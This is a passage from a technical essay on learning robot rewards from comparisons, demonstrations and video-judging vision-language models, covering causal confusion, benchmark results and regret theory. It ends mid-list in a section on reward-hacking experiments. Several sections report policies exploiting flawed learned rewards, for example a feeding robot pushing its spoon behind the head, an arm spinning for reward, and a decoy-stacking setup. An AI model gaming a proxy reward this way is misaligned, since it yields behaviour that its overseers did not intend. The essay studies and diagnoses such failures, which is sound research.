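The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 3 gives 95%. The loss for each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the person's actual choice. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss.

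Suppose rollout A opens the upper drawer, rollout B opens the middle one, and the person prefers B. An untrained reward model gives A a total reward of 1.0 and B a total of 0.5. It therefore gives the person's choice a probability of 1/(1 + e^0.5), or 0.38, and the loss is 0.97. A gradient descent step with a learning rate of 1 raises B's total and lowers A's by 1 − 0.38 = 0.62 each, to 1.12 and 0.38. The probability rises to 0.68 and the loss falls to 0.39.

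This calculation doesn't include the reason B was better. Suppose the model's reward is ax + bz, where x is 1 if the middle drawer is open and z measures how low the arm ends up. In every comparison, the preferred rollout has x = 1 and z = 1, and the other has x = 0 and z = 0. The difference in reward is a + b, so setting the weights (a, b) to (2, 0), (0, 2) or (1, 1) gives the same loss of 0.13. If both weights start at zero, training raises them equally, because they affect the loss in the same way.

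With both weights at 1, the model gets every comparison right. But a policy trained on it might learn to press the arm to the floor, which makes z equal to 3 and gives a reward of 3 with the drawer still shut. Opening the drawer as in the demonstrated rollouts gives a reward of only 2. More comparisons of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

### Causal confusion in imitation

Researchers described this kind of mistake earlier in policies that copy demonstrations directly, without learning a reward. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) opens with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. Both see the road, but one also sees the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The network that sees the dashboard drives worse. It can predict braking from the light, so on the road it doesn't brake without the light, which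 only its own braking would switch on.

Causal confusion means relying on a feature that accompanied the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving game as evidence that this happens in practice. A policy that could see the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that couldn't. But when the policies drove, it covered little more than half the distance the other did and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with the other's 3.4. De Haan and colleagues produced the same pattern in five simpler tasks by adding the previous action to the policy's inputs. In the video game Pong, this lowered both the policy's error on held-out demonstrations and its score in play.

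Their remedy was to train one network that could act on any subset of its inputs, run it with different subsets, and keep the subset that earned the highest return. On two control tasks, a few tens of attempts were enough to identify the true causes. But the method needs inputs that separate into meaningful variables, and either a return for each attempt or an expert to consult. Someone still trying to learn the reward has no such return. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) also notes that these tests used simplified environments with the misleading variable added by hand.

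Engineers still run into the problem. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) call it a persistent risk of imitation learning and mention robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. They acknowledge that some researchers instead attribute the problem to how a policy's own errors change what it sees next.

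Guo and colleagues encountered a form of this problem while training a small network to correct a large model's movements from an operator's takeovers. They prove that if the small network receives the large model's action as an input, its task becomes equivalent to learning the operator's whole action from scratch, so they removed that input. After two hours of human data, the success rate for inserting a real plug into a socket rose from 10.0% to 53.3%.

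### Accurate reward models that train bad policies

Reward models that learn from comparisons can make the same kind of mistake. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studies this in three simulated tasks. In the first, Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. In the second, a robot has to feed a person with a spoon, and in the third, a robot has to scratch an itch on a person's arm.

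Each simulator came with a written reward, which Tien and colleagues treated as the true one. They trained a good policy on it, then made that policy act at random on anywhere from none to all of its steps. This produced 324 rollouts ranging from expert to useless. They compared every pair by true reward, which gave 52,326 comparisons. They then trained a neural network on these comparisons to learn a reward, and trained a new policy on that learned reward for a million steps. The test set contained 1,770 comparisons among 60 other rollouts.

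| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Poor training can't explain the low success rates, because the policies did optimize the learned reward. On all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the policy trained on the true reward did. For feeding, the scores were 277 and 124.

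The feeding robot shows how this can happen. Nearly all the rollouts approached the mouth from in front of the face. The true reward used the distance between spoon and mouth, which is never negative. The learned reward instead relied on a signed difference, which changes sign once the spoon passes the mouth. If d is how far the spoon is in front of the mouth, the two can be simplified as follows:

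| Spoon position | Reward from distance, −\|d\| | Reward from signed difference, −d |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front | −30 | −30 |
| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | −20 | +20 |

The two columns agree wherever there was training data. A policy trained on the second column is rewarded for continuing, so the robot learned to move its spoon toward and even behind the person's head.

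In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. Speed happened to correlate slightly with reward in the rollouts, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. The policy spun the arm much faster than any arm in the data, which turned that small weight into a large reward. The model correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target, unless the folded arm was spinning fast.

These results come from synthetic comparisons and fairly small networks that received measurements, not images. The effect also isn't universal. On a simulated running robot, the learned reward roughly agreed with the true one once it was trained on 7,140 comparisons. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the true reward being simple, since it depends almost entirely on forward speed.

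### Distractors, noise and hidden variables

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time. They first removed distractors, which are inputs that play no part in the true reward, such as the joint angles and speeds in Reacher. Performance improved greatly without them and got worse almost in proportion to how many remained. Removing distractors didn't fix the feeding robot, because the model had misused an input that does matter, the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

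Errors in the answers also did harm. Tien and colleagues simulated people who chose with some randomness (giving the wrong answer in fewer than 3% of comparisons), gave more weight to the end of a rollout, skipped pairs in which both rollouts were bad, or gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Policies got much worse while test accuracy stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy trained worse policies than others with 98.5%, so choosing a reward model by accuracy could have meant choosing the wrong one.

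The largest drop came from hiding part of the state. In this version of the feeding task, a reward model with all the relevant inputs produced a policy with 97.3% success. When information about the food was removed from the model's inputs, success fell to 4.0%, and the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled what was on it. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without that information, so the failure came from the learned reward. A model trained on pictures with the upper drawer out of frame has a similar problem, because it has to fit the person's choices using whatever else is visible.

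Learning failed on the itch-scratching task even with all the relevant measurements, perfect answers and no distractors. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since the last contact, and doesn't press too hard. The network received the numbers needed to work this out but didn't learn how to combine them. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added one input indicating whether the robot had just made a valid scratch.

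### Collecting more data, and wider data

Collecting more comparisons from the same sources helped only one of the three tasks much:

| Success with learned reward | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 4% | 5% | 10% |
| Feeding | 6% | 44% | 60% |
| Itch scratching | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Larger networks didn't reliably help either. Tien and colleagues compared a larger and a smaller reward model with the true reward using EPIC, a distance that is 0 when two rewards are equivalent. The larger model was slightly closer to the true reward on behaviour like the training data (0.21 against 0.23), but farther from it on the behaviour that policies learned (0.71 against 0.60). They also tried penalizing policies for straying from the training data, using a second network to detect unfamiliar behaviour. Performance got worse, apparently because the policy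 could exploit the second network too.

More varied data should help more than additional data from the same situations, because it can include cases where the true cause and the feature correlated with it do not occur together. One source of such data is the policy's own behaviour. Tien and colleagues also tested this by repeatedly taking ten rollouts from the latest policy, comparing them with one another and with the original rollouts, and retraining both the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model's test error was very low, but the policies were still poor.

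They call this test preliminary, and each round included only a little retraining. Asking a person about the highest-scoring images did repair the reward on the real arm that Singh and colleagues used for pushing, draping and shelving. Success in those tasks was visible in a single image, which probably made the person's answers easier to learn from.

Another way to widen the data is to construct comparisons that change one thing at a time. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) does this for reward models that score written answers. A language model rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one respect, such as accuracy, and the reward model learns to detect the difference. The method also matches pairs of answers with an unrelated question and labels them as ties, which trains the reward model to ignore features such as length. Average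 accuracy on a standard benchmark improved by up to 5.4%.

Text is easy to rewrite, but a robot team would have to stage the equivalent change physically. For the drawer, they could record the same arm movement twice, once with the middle drawer free to open and once with it locked. If a person prefers one of those rollouts, the arm movement can't be the reason.

### Asking about what the demonstrations left out

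A robot can also ask about the gaps in its data. Merker and colleagues built a system that looks for features people may have neglected:

1. It measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. If the cup's angle hardly changes but its distance from the laptop ranges widely, the person probably controlled the angle and not the distance.
2. It compares this variation with simulated demonstrations in which the feature did or didn't matter, because normal variation differs from one feature to another.
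3. A language model helps to rule out features that people are unlikely to care about.
4. The robot says which feature it is unsure about, such as distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account.
5. The learning algorithm combines both sets, giving each feature more weight in the demonstrations where the person was attending to it.

The question in step 4 deliberately changes what the person pays attention to. If the distance still varies after the person has been told to think about it, they probably don't care about it. In simulation and in a study of people using a real robot arm, these targeted requests recovered the intended reward better than random requests or further demonstrations without guidance.

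The system needs a starting list of possible features and can't ask about one that isn't on it. It may also miss a feature that stayed constant for some other reason. If the laptop was always at the far edge of the table, its distance from the cup might look carefully controlled.

Sometimes an instruction shows what matters to the person giving it. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to read instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop" and mark which of 19 measurements were relevant. During training, the method changed each irrelevant measurement at random and penalized the reward model if its output changed. This directly tests whether the reward model relies on irrelevant measurements, a mistake that ordinary training misses. The method did up to 15% better than earlier methods that use language, with up to 4.7 times less data.

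A list of relevant measurements wouldn't have prevented the feeding robot's failure, though, because it would include the spoon's position relative to the mouth but not how the reward should depend on that position.

### Stated reasons

A comparison conveys at most one bit of information. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, also ask for a short reason. In their example, a robot has to pick up the larger of two boxes. If the larger box is red in every comparison, a reward model can get them all right by scoring red boxes higher. A human listener who is told "because the box is larger" can rule out colour as the reason. Their method, ReCouPLe, is designed to make the reward model use the reason too.

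A trained network turns each rollout into a list of numbers, φ. A language model that stays fixed during training turns the task description into a list θ and the reason into a list ψ, both of the same length as φ. The reward is the product φ·θ. ReCouPLe splits φ into the part that points along the reason and the remainder:

```
φ_reason = (φ·ψ / |ψ|²) ψ
φ_rest   = φ − φ_reason
```

Multiplying each part by θ splits the reward in the same way. For example, suppose each list has two numbers and the reason points along the first, so ψ = (1, 0). Let θ = (0.8, 0.6), and suppose the network has learned to represent size in the first number and colour in the second.

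| Box picked up | φ | Reward from reason | Reward from rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large red | (2, 1) | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Small blue | (1, −1) | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Large blue | (2, −1) | 1.6 | −0.6 | 1.0 |
| Small red | (1, 1) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The model ranks the first two rows correctly, and these are the only kind it sees in training. When the colours are swapped, it prefers the small red box to the large blue one. ReCouPLe trains the network with three losses:

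- The reason loss is the Bradley-Terry loss computed from the reason's share of the reward alone. For the first two rows, the difference is 0.8, which gives a probability of 0.69 and a loss of 0.37.
- The consistency loss keeps the rest of the reward from explaining the choice. A strict version penalizes the squared difference between the two remainders, here (0.6 + 0.6)² = 1.44. A looser version only asks the reason's difference to exceed the remainder's, and adds the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the total.
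- The ratio loss applies when the reason's share of the reward exceeds a set fraction, so that the network doesn't put everything into that share.

If training shrinks the second number from 1 to 0.1, the large blue box scores 1.54 and the small red one 0.86, which is the right order.

The example assumed that the first number stands for size, but the network has to learn that. In a single task where the large box is always red, the network could represent redness along the reason's direction and still satisfy all three losses. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained on several tasks at once, and in their colour tests the larger cube was red when the robot had to pick it up and blue when the robot had to place it in a bin. The reason "the cube is larger" applied to both tasks, so redness could not explain both sets of choices. The method therefore depends on varied data as well as on the reasons.

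They generated 1,000 comparisons per task in simulation, then tested the reward models with the colours swapped:

| Reward model | Pick up | Place in bin |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only, one task | 54% | 83% |
| Comparisons only, both tasks | 60% | 82% |
| Reasons as an extra training target | 62% | 80% |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 63% | 81% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 82% | 94% |

Every model scored at least 94% with the original colours. On the picking-up task, the strict version was about 1.5 times as accurate as the model trained on one task without reasons. Adding the reasons as another training target did little. ReCouPLe's average accuracy fell from 87% to 73% without the consistency loss, which therefore accounts for most of the gain. In a test with four tasks, though, the strict version scored 86% on pulling a cube, while the model trained on comparisons alone scored 91%.

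The differences were larger when the models saw images. With four tasks, accuracy on pulling with swapped colours was 59% for comparisons alone and at least 98% for both versions of ReCouPLe. A model trained only on pulling scored 5%, so it nearly always followed the colour.

Another experiment tested transfer to a new task. The models were trained on pushing a puck, pushing it past a wall, and lifting it over a wall, then tested on rollouts of lifting it with no wall. ReCouPLe was right 63% to 66% of the time and the other methods about 55%, where chance is 50%. Though the gain in accuracy was modest, policies trained on ReCouPLe's reward for a new task performed up to twice as well as those trained on the other methods' rewards.

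People wouldn't have to explain every choice. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, the strict version still scored 78% on picking up a cube with swapped colours. Using 16 phrasings of the reason raised its accuracy from 82% to 87%.

However, a program, not a person, supplied all of these reasons. In the cube tasks, it attached the correct reason to every comparison. In the puck tasks, the true reward was a sum of known components, and the program was more likely to pick a component as the reason the more that component favoured the preferred rollout. For three components with advantages of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Such reasons are incomplete and occasionally misleading, but each names a component of the true reward. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes reasons are available and reliable, and that real ones may be noisy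 or costly to collect.

One alternative doesn't rely on people's explanations of their choices. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply it to reward models that judge text. They train a network to separate what predicts people's preferences from what doesn't, and base the reward only on what does. But if colour and size always go together in the comparisons, both predict the preference equally well, and the network has no basis for discarding colour.

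In ReCouPLe, a wrong or partial reason affects what the reward model learns to ignore. Suppose a person prefers a rollout that opened the middle drawer quickly and left the upper one alone, but says only that it was faster. The strict consistency loss then trains the model to treat the upper drawer as irrelevant to that choice. The looser version of the loss lets the upper drawer count, as long as speed counts more. If the person never noticed the upper drawer, or the camera angle hid it, they won't mention it in any reason they give.

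## Reward models that judge video of any task

A success classifier for one task needs new photographs and a new training run whenever the task changes. Researchers have since built reward models that take a video of a robot and a written instruction, and return a score for how much of the task the robot has done. With such a model, someone could specify a task by typing only "open the middle drawer". Most of these models start from a vision-language model (VLM), a neural network that is trained on large collections of images and text and can answer questions about pictures or video.

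### Asking a vision-language model for progress

The simplest approach is to use a VLM without further training. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) gave 30 frames from a robot video to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and asked what percentage of the task was complete in each. When the frames were in order, the percentages rose steadily whether or not the robot succeeded. Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), therefore shuffles the frames so the model can't infer progress from their order. It still identifies the first frame, because otherwise the shuffled frames of a drawer opening could equally show it closing.

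To test GVL on many robots without labeling progress by hand, the researchers introduced Value-Order Correlation (VOC), the rank correlation between the predicted progress percentages and the true order of the frames in a successful video. VOC is 1 if the percentages always rise, about 0 if they are unrelated to time, and −1 if they always fall. Four frames with predictions of 0%, 30%, 20% and 90% have a VOC of 0.8. GVL averaged 0.74 on one large dataset, compared with −0.08 when they asked about each frame separately. On 250 harder two-armed tasks, such as folding a dress, the median was 0.12, and it rose to 0.37 when the prompt included one example of the same task.

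Ma and colleagues then used GVL to improve imitation, giving more weight to the parts of a demonstration where the predicted percentage rose. In ten real trials per task, successes went up from 6.5 to 9 for closing a laptop but down from 6 to 4 for opening a drawer. The overhead camera didn't show the drawer clearly enough to reveal progress, and GVL's VOC on that task was only 0.09. Ten trials are too few to be sure of either change, but the only other task where performance fell also had a VOC below 0.2.

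GVL does much worse with smaller, openly available models. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that these models could follow the video but were bad at writing numbers. TOPReward shows the model the video so far and asks whether it is true that the robot completes the instruction. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model's next word is "True". On a benchmark of 497 successful rollouts, this method raised the VOC of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL from 0.32 to 0.94, with no extra training.

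A score that rises with time regardless of the instruction would also have a VOC of 1 on these videos. Chen and colleagues therefore paired 150 successful videos with both the right instruction and instructions from other tasks. The average reward was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with a wrong one, which correspond to probabilities of about 19% and 0.6%. The score does depend on the instruction, but these averages don't show how well it distinguishes instructions that differ slightly, such as "middle" versus "upper".

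The wording of the prompt matters a good deal. An earlier version used the probability of the instruction's own words given the video as the reward. It worked less well, perhaps because an apple in the video makes the word "apple" likely even if nobody has peeled it. Putting the prompt in a chat format can also make the scores much worse.

### Making failed examples from successful ones

A VLM can also be fine-tuned on robot videos with scores, but most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations. A model trained only on these could learn to give everything full marks. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, made failed examples from successful videos in two ways:

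- **Relabeling** keeps the video and changes the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure at cleaning the pot.
- **Truncation** keeps the instruction and cuts the video short, so that the robot gets only part of the way.

To relabel a video, one model describes it in detail, and a language model proposes instructions that the video would satisfy only partly or not at all. For both methods, a VLM then discards examples whose score doesn't fit a written scale. Applied to the drawer, the scale might look like this:

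| Score | Final state | Drawer example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No relevant change | The middle drawer is still shut |
| 2 | A small, insufficient change | It is open a crack |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet | It is half open |
| 4 | One minor requirement unmet | It is a few millimetres short |
| 5 | Every requirement met | It is fully open |

As under the 54 mm rule, opening both drawers would presumably get full marks.

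Lee and colleagues chose five levels after an experiment in simulation. Policies trained with a learned progress score did almost as well as those trained with the simulator's true success signal, and much better than those trained with a learned score that only marked success or failure. A continuous progress score had no clear advantage over five levels, which people find easier to label consistently.

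The finished dataset has 45,072 training examples and 2,831 test examples, with no task descriptions in common. A person checked every test example. Of the test examples, 1,000 come from RoboArena, a collection of rollouts by real robot policies that people had already scored, so their failures are genuine. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3-VL on the training set and compared 22 models on the test set, which they call RoboRewardBench. For some of these models, the table gives the average distance between the model's score and the correct one. If all five scores were equally common, always answering 3 would give an average error of 1.2.

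| Rank | Model | Error on all datasets | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| 4 | RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| 7 | Qwen3-VL 8B, not fine-tuned | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| 22 | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

The general-purpose models in this comparison date from 2025, so the ranking is already old. The averages also hide large differences between datasets. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one dataset and 1.37 on another, and RoboReward 8B's was 1.39 on a set of tasks that use two robot arms.

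Training on constructed failures reduced the smaller RoboReward model's overall error from 1.450 to 0.845, but made little difference on RoboArena, where the error was 0.797 without them and 0.806 with them. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that RoboArena covers only one type of robot, so training on its failures doesn't prepare a model for other robots. But outside RoboArena, the test failures were also made by relabeling and truncation, so the improvement there may partly reflect practice at recognizing constructed failures, which could be easier to recognize than real ones.

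Training a real robot is a better test. Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve an arm's policy on two tasks in settings that RoboReward had not seen, with a reward only at the end of each attempt:

| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
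| A person | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the gap between 80% and 90% is only two trials. RoboReward clearly beat the general robotics model, which had the higher error on the benchmark. The human labels did not take much work here, though. Training lasted 6,000 steps, with up to 70 steps per attempt, so the person may have judged fewer than a hundred attempts. A general reward model saves more work when a robot has many tasks to learn.

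### Learning from pairs of videos

Truncated videos stop partway along a successful path, but real failures often leave that path. If a robot opens the drawer, loses its grip and knocks the drawer shut, it's hard to say what percentage of the task is complete at each moment, but much easier to say that a successful rollout is better than this one.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, used such comparisons to learn from failed rollouts that have no progress labels. Their dataset contains more than a million rollouts from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people and simulated robots. The reward model, Robometer, is a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter VLM. During training it receives an instruction and eight frames from each of two videos, and has two main objectives:

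- **Progress.** In a successful video of T frames, the target at frame t is t/T, so the fourth of eight frames has a target of 0.5. The network assigns probabilities to ten levels of progress, and the reward is the average level weighted by those probabilities.
- **Preference.** The network outputs the probability that one video fits the instruction better than the other. The loss is −log P, as when a reward model learns from people's comparisons.

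A further output predicts whether the task is finished. A program builds pairs of videos in which the better one is already known, so nobody has to compare them by hand. Some pairs contain a success and a failure at the same task. Others contain videos of two different tasks, with an instruction that fits only one of them. The rest contain a successful video and a copy that runs partly backward, so that a drawer, for example, opens and then closes again.

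In the Bradley-Terry formula, a comparison directly changes the rewards of both rollouts. Robometer's preference and progress scores are separate outputs of one network, so comparisons affect the reward only through the layers that the two outputs share. Liang and colleagues found that this was enough to make a large difference on robots and scenes outside the training data:

| Training | Correlation with time on successful videos | Kendall's τ between rollouts |
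|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress and preference | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Progress and preference, with failed rollouts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Kendall's τ measures how well the final scores rank failed, partly successful and successful rollouts of the same task. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.31 means about 66% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 means about 82%. The correlation with time barely changed, so a test on successful videos alone would not have shown the improvement.

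Liang and colleagues used online reinforcement learning to train a robot arm to put a bowl on a table. Robometer supplied the reward and determined when each attempt ended, while a person only reset the scene. In about 45 minutes, the success rate rose from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% using RoboReward 4B. RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt and rewarded the mistake. On a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then adding the lid, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%.

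They also tested offline learning, in which the policy learns from a fixed set of recordings. The recordings mixed expert and clumsy demonstrations from a robot not in Robometer's training data. On two tasks, policies trained on Robometer's rewards succeeded 2.4 times as often, on average, as those trained on the better of RoboReward and a sparse reward. Robometer worked best with a discount factor of 0.9, the lowest they tried. Such heavy discounting does less harm when every step has a useful reward.

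Robometer can't measure force or how firmly the gripper is holding something, and it receives only a few frames of a long task. It is also the model that scored opening the upper drawer as highly as opening the middle one. Its training includes videos paired with the wrong instruction, but two tasks chosen at random usually differ in much more than which drawer to open, so few of these pairs may teach that distinction.

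### Learning a value function from the robot's own attempts

The alternative is to learn what progress looks like for one particular robot. Amin and colleagues did this in RECAP, the method used to train π*0.6. Their value function predicts how many steps remain until success, and they use those predictions to decide how to tag each action.

Suppose the value function predicts that 40 steps remain when the gripper reaches the drawer handle. Ten steps later, 30 should remain. If the prediction is 25, the robot has done five steps better than expected. If the gripper has slipped and the prediction has risen to 45, the robot has done 15 steps worse than expected.

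Robometer's progress targets depend on how far through a successful video each frame comes. RECAP's value function instead learns how this robot's attempts usually turn out. If the robot often drops the handle when gripping it by the edge, the predicted number of remaining steps will be high for that grip, even if the frame looks much like success. The drawbacks are that someone has to label the outcomes of the robot's attempts, and the predictions can go out of date as the policy changes.

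RECAP more than doubled throughput on long tasks such as making espresso. However, its tasks and robots differ from those used to test Robometer, so the results don't show which kind of reward works better.

### Scoring each moment and each movement

RoboReward gives one score at the end of an attempt, which leaves the robot without feedback on the way. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, trained separate models to estimate progress from the current image, to detect completion, and to say which of two frames is closer to the goal. They then compared several reward models by using each to refine the same policy in simulation, with a new score every ten steps:

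| Reward | Success rate after training |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |
| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% |
| Robometer | 57.4% |
| Large Reward Models, progress | 58.9% |
| The simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

Training with TOPReward or RoboReward made the policy worse. RoboReward was at a disadvantage because it was designed to score finished attempts. Wu and colleagues trained only one policy per reward, so a difference of a point or two could be due to chance. Training on the sum of their own three rewards gave 55.3%, worse than training on any one of them alone.

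On real robots, the progress scores determined which of its own rollouts a policy imitated. Success at opening a drawer, measured over 60 trials, rose from 46.7% to 61.7%. When the same VLM without fine-tuning chose the rollouts, success fell to 18.3%. But the VLM without fine-tuning did slightly better than the fine-tuned one on pulling a tissue from a box, raising success from 8.3% to 95.0%, compared with 88.3% for the fine-tuned VLM.

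Progress scores have another weakness, which is that they can stay high after a mistake. If the robot drops an object just above its destination, the scene may still look nearly finished. In *Dream2Reward*, from August 2026, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) score the latest movement instead. Their model, trained only on successful videos, predicts how the scene should change over the next half second. Both the predicted change and the actual one are lists of numbers that summarize the images, and the reward is

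```
a × m − 0.3 × (1 − m)
```

where a is the cosine of the angle between the two changes, and m is the smaller of their sizes divided by the larger. For example:

| Actual change | a | m | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right direction, half the size | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Right direction, twice the size | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Opposite direction, right size | −1 | 1 | −1 |
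| No change | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |

On 400 real rollouts, Dream2Reward scored a random success above a random failure 95% of the time, about the same as Robometer's 93%. Dream2Reward reacted to mistakes faster, though. In a separate set of poor rollouts, 74.5% of its rewards were below the neutral level, compared with 41.3% of Robometer's.

Zhang and colleagues then used both models for offline learning on four real tasks. Policies trained with Dream2Reward succeeded in 34.5% of 200 trials, those trained with Robometer in 28%, and those trained by imitation alone in 17%. Dream2Reward's improvement over imitation is too large to be chance, but its lead over Robometer could be. In simulation, Dream2Reward also trained policies to close a drawer and a microwave almost every time.

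A reward model that compares each movement with a typical success may give a low reward to a robot that opens the drawer in an unusual but effective way, such as by hooking the handle from the side. Other models from the summer of 2026 address different problems. For example, DenseReward synthesizes failures for training, and VLM-AR3L combines absolute scores with relative ones.

### What a fixed test set can show

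The ranking of these models depends heavily on who chose the test. On Chen and colleagues' benchmark, TOPReward's scores follow the order of frames better than Robometer's (0.94 against 0.86). On Liang and colleagues' test of ranking failed and successful rollouts, TOPReward has a Kendall's τ of 0.13, against 0.64 for Robometer. These results can both hold because the first test uses only successful videos. A model that does well on it could be useful for spotting the slow parts of a good demonstration but poor at detecting whether a robot has failed.

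Wan and colleagues describe a verifier whose accuracy differed by eight percentage points between real recordings and model-generated videos of the same tasks.

A reward model's score on a suitable test still helps predict how well it will train a robot. In simulation, Lee and colleagues trained policies with reward models of varying accuracy and found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out rollouts and the success of the policy it trained. When there isn't time to train a robot with each of two reward models, the more accurate one is a sensible choice.

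But models with the same average error can make different mistakes. Suppose a test set has 100 successes that should score 5 and 100 failures that should score 1. One model gives every success a 4 and gets every failure right. Another scores 25 failures as 5 and gets everything else right. Both have an average error of 0.5. The first always ranks success above failure, so training a policy on its scores still favors opening the middle drawer. The second model's errors, like a success detector's, do the most harm if they follow a pattern, such as accepting rollouts that open the upper drawer.

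## What training does to a flawed visual reward

A reward model that did well on a test set can become much less accurate once a policy trains on its scores, because the policy produces rollouts unlike those in the test. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives an example from a traffic simulation. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so ordinary traffic gave little sign that the proxy reward was wrong about such stops. The policy trained on that reward learned to stop there indefinitely.

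Sometimes the failure is easy to notice. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a simulated robot on a nut-assembly task using a VLM's scores. The scores rose during training because the VLM accepted many unfinished attempts, but the robot never completed the task. A failure is harder to notice when it becomes more common while the success rate is also rising.

### Low error and high regret

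Regret is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best possible policy. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved that a reward model with low error on its data can still produce a policy with high regret. The result depends on which comes first, the error or the data:

- For any fixed average error above zero, there are data distributions on which a reward model can be that accurate and still lead to high regret.
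- For a fixed data distribution that covers every state and action, a sufficiently low error does guarantee low regret.

They also showed that similar problems remain when training penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a simple case that helps explain both halves. In a version adapted to the drawer, suppose the robot yanks open the upper drawer in one rollout in 1,000. That rollout's true reward is −1, but the reward model gives it +1. The model correctly gives every other rollout 0. The mean squared error is 2²/1,000, or 0.004, and a random test set of 500 rollouts has a 61% chance of containing no such rollout. But a policy that maximizes the model's reward will yank open the upper drawer every time.

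If the bad rollout were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the error would be 1,000 times smaller, but the trained policy would be just as bad. So no single error level is safe for every dataset. But if every kind of rollout makes up at least one in 1,000 of the data, an error below 0.004 rules out a mistake this large.

Dandapanthula and colleagues also prove an upper bound on regret for language models trained with a penalty for changing too much. The bound multiplies the reward's error on the labeled data by a coverage factor, which is large when training could make some output far more common than it was in that data.

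### The *CriticHack* experiments

Wan and colleagues searched the literature through July 2026 and found controlled experiments on language models that measured the gap between a verifier's accuracy and its value for training, but none in robotics. Luo and colleagues reported such an experiment for robot policies in *CriticHack* in October 2026. They trained the policies with fixed visual reward models and classified the policies' behavior from simulator records that the reward models did not receive.

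The study covers the middle-drawer task and a stacking task. On the drawer task, a rollout counts as a wrong-object failure if it misses the 54 mm target and opens the upper drawer more than 20 mm further. On the stacking task, the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, and a rollout counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot stacks a decoy cube instead. The decoy is either blue or a similar red.

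The main drawer experiment started from a policy that had learned only from demonstrations. Each training run gave it 5,040 practice attempts, with a reward at the end of each. Luo and colleagues then tested the starting policy and every trained policy on the same 512 simulated starting conditions. They compared four rewards:

- Robometer's estimate of the probability of success.
- The score from RoboReward 8B.
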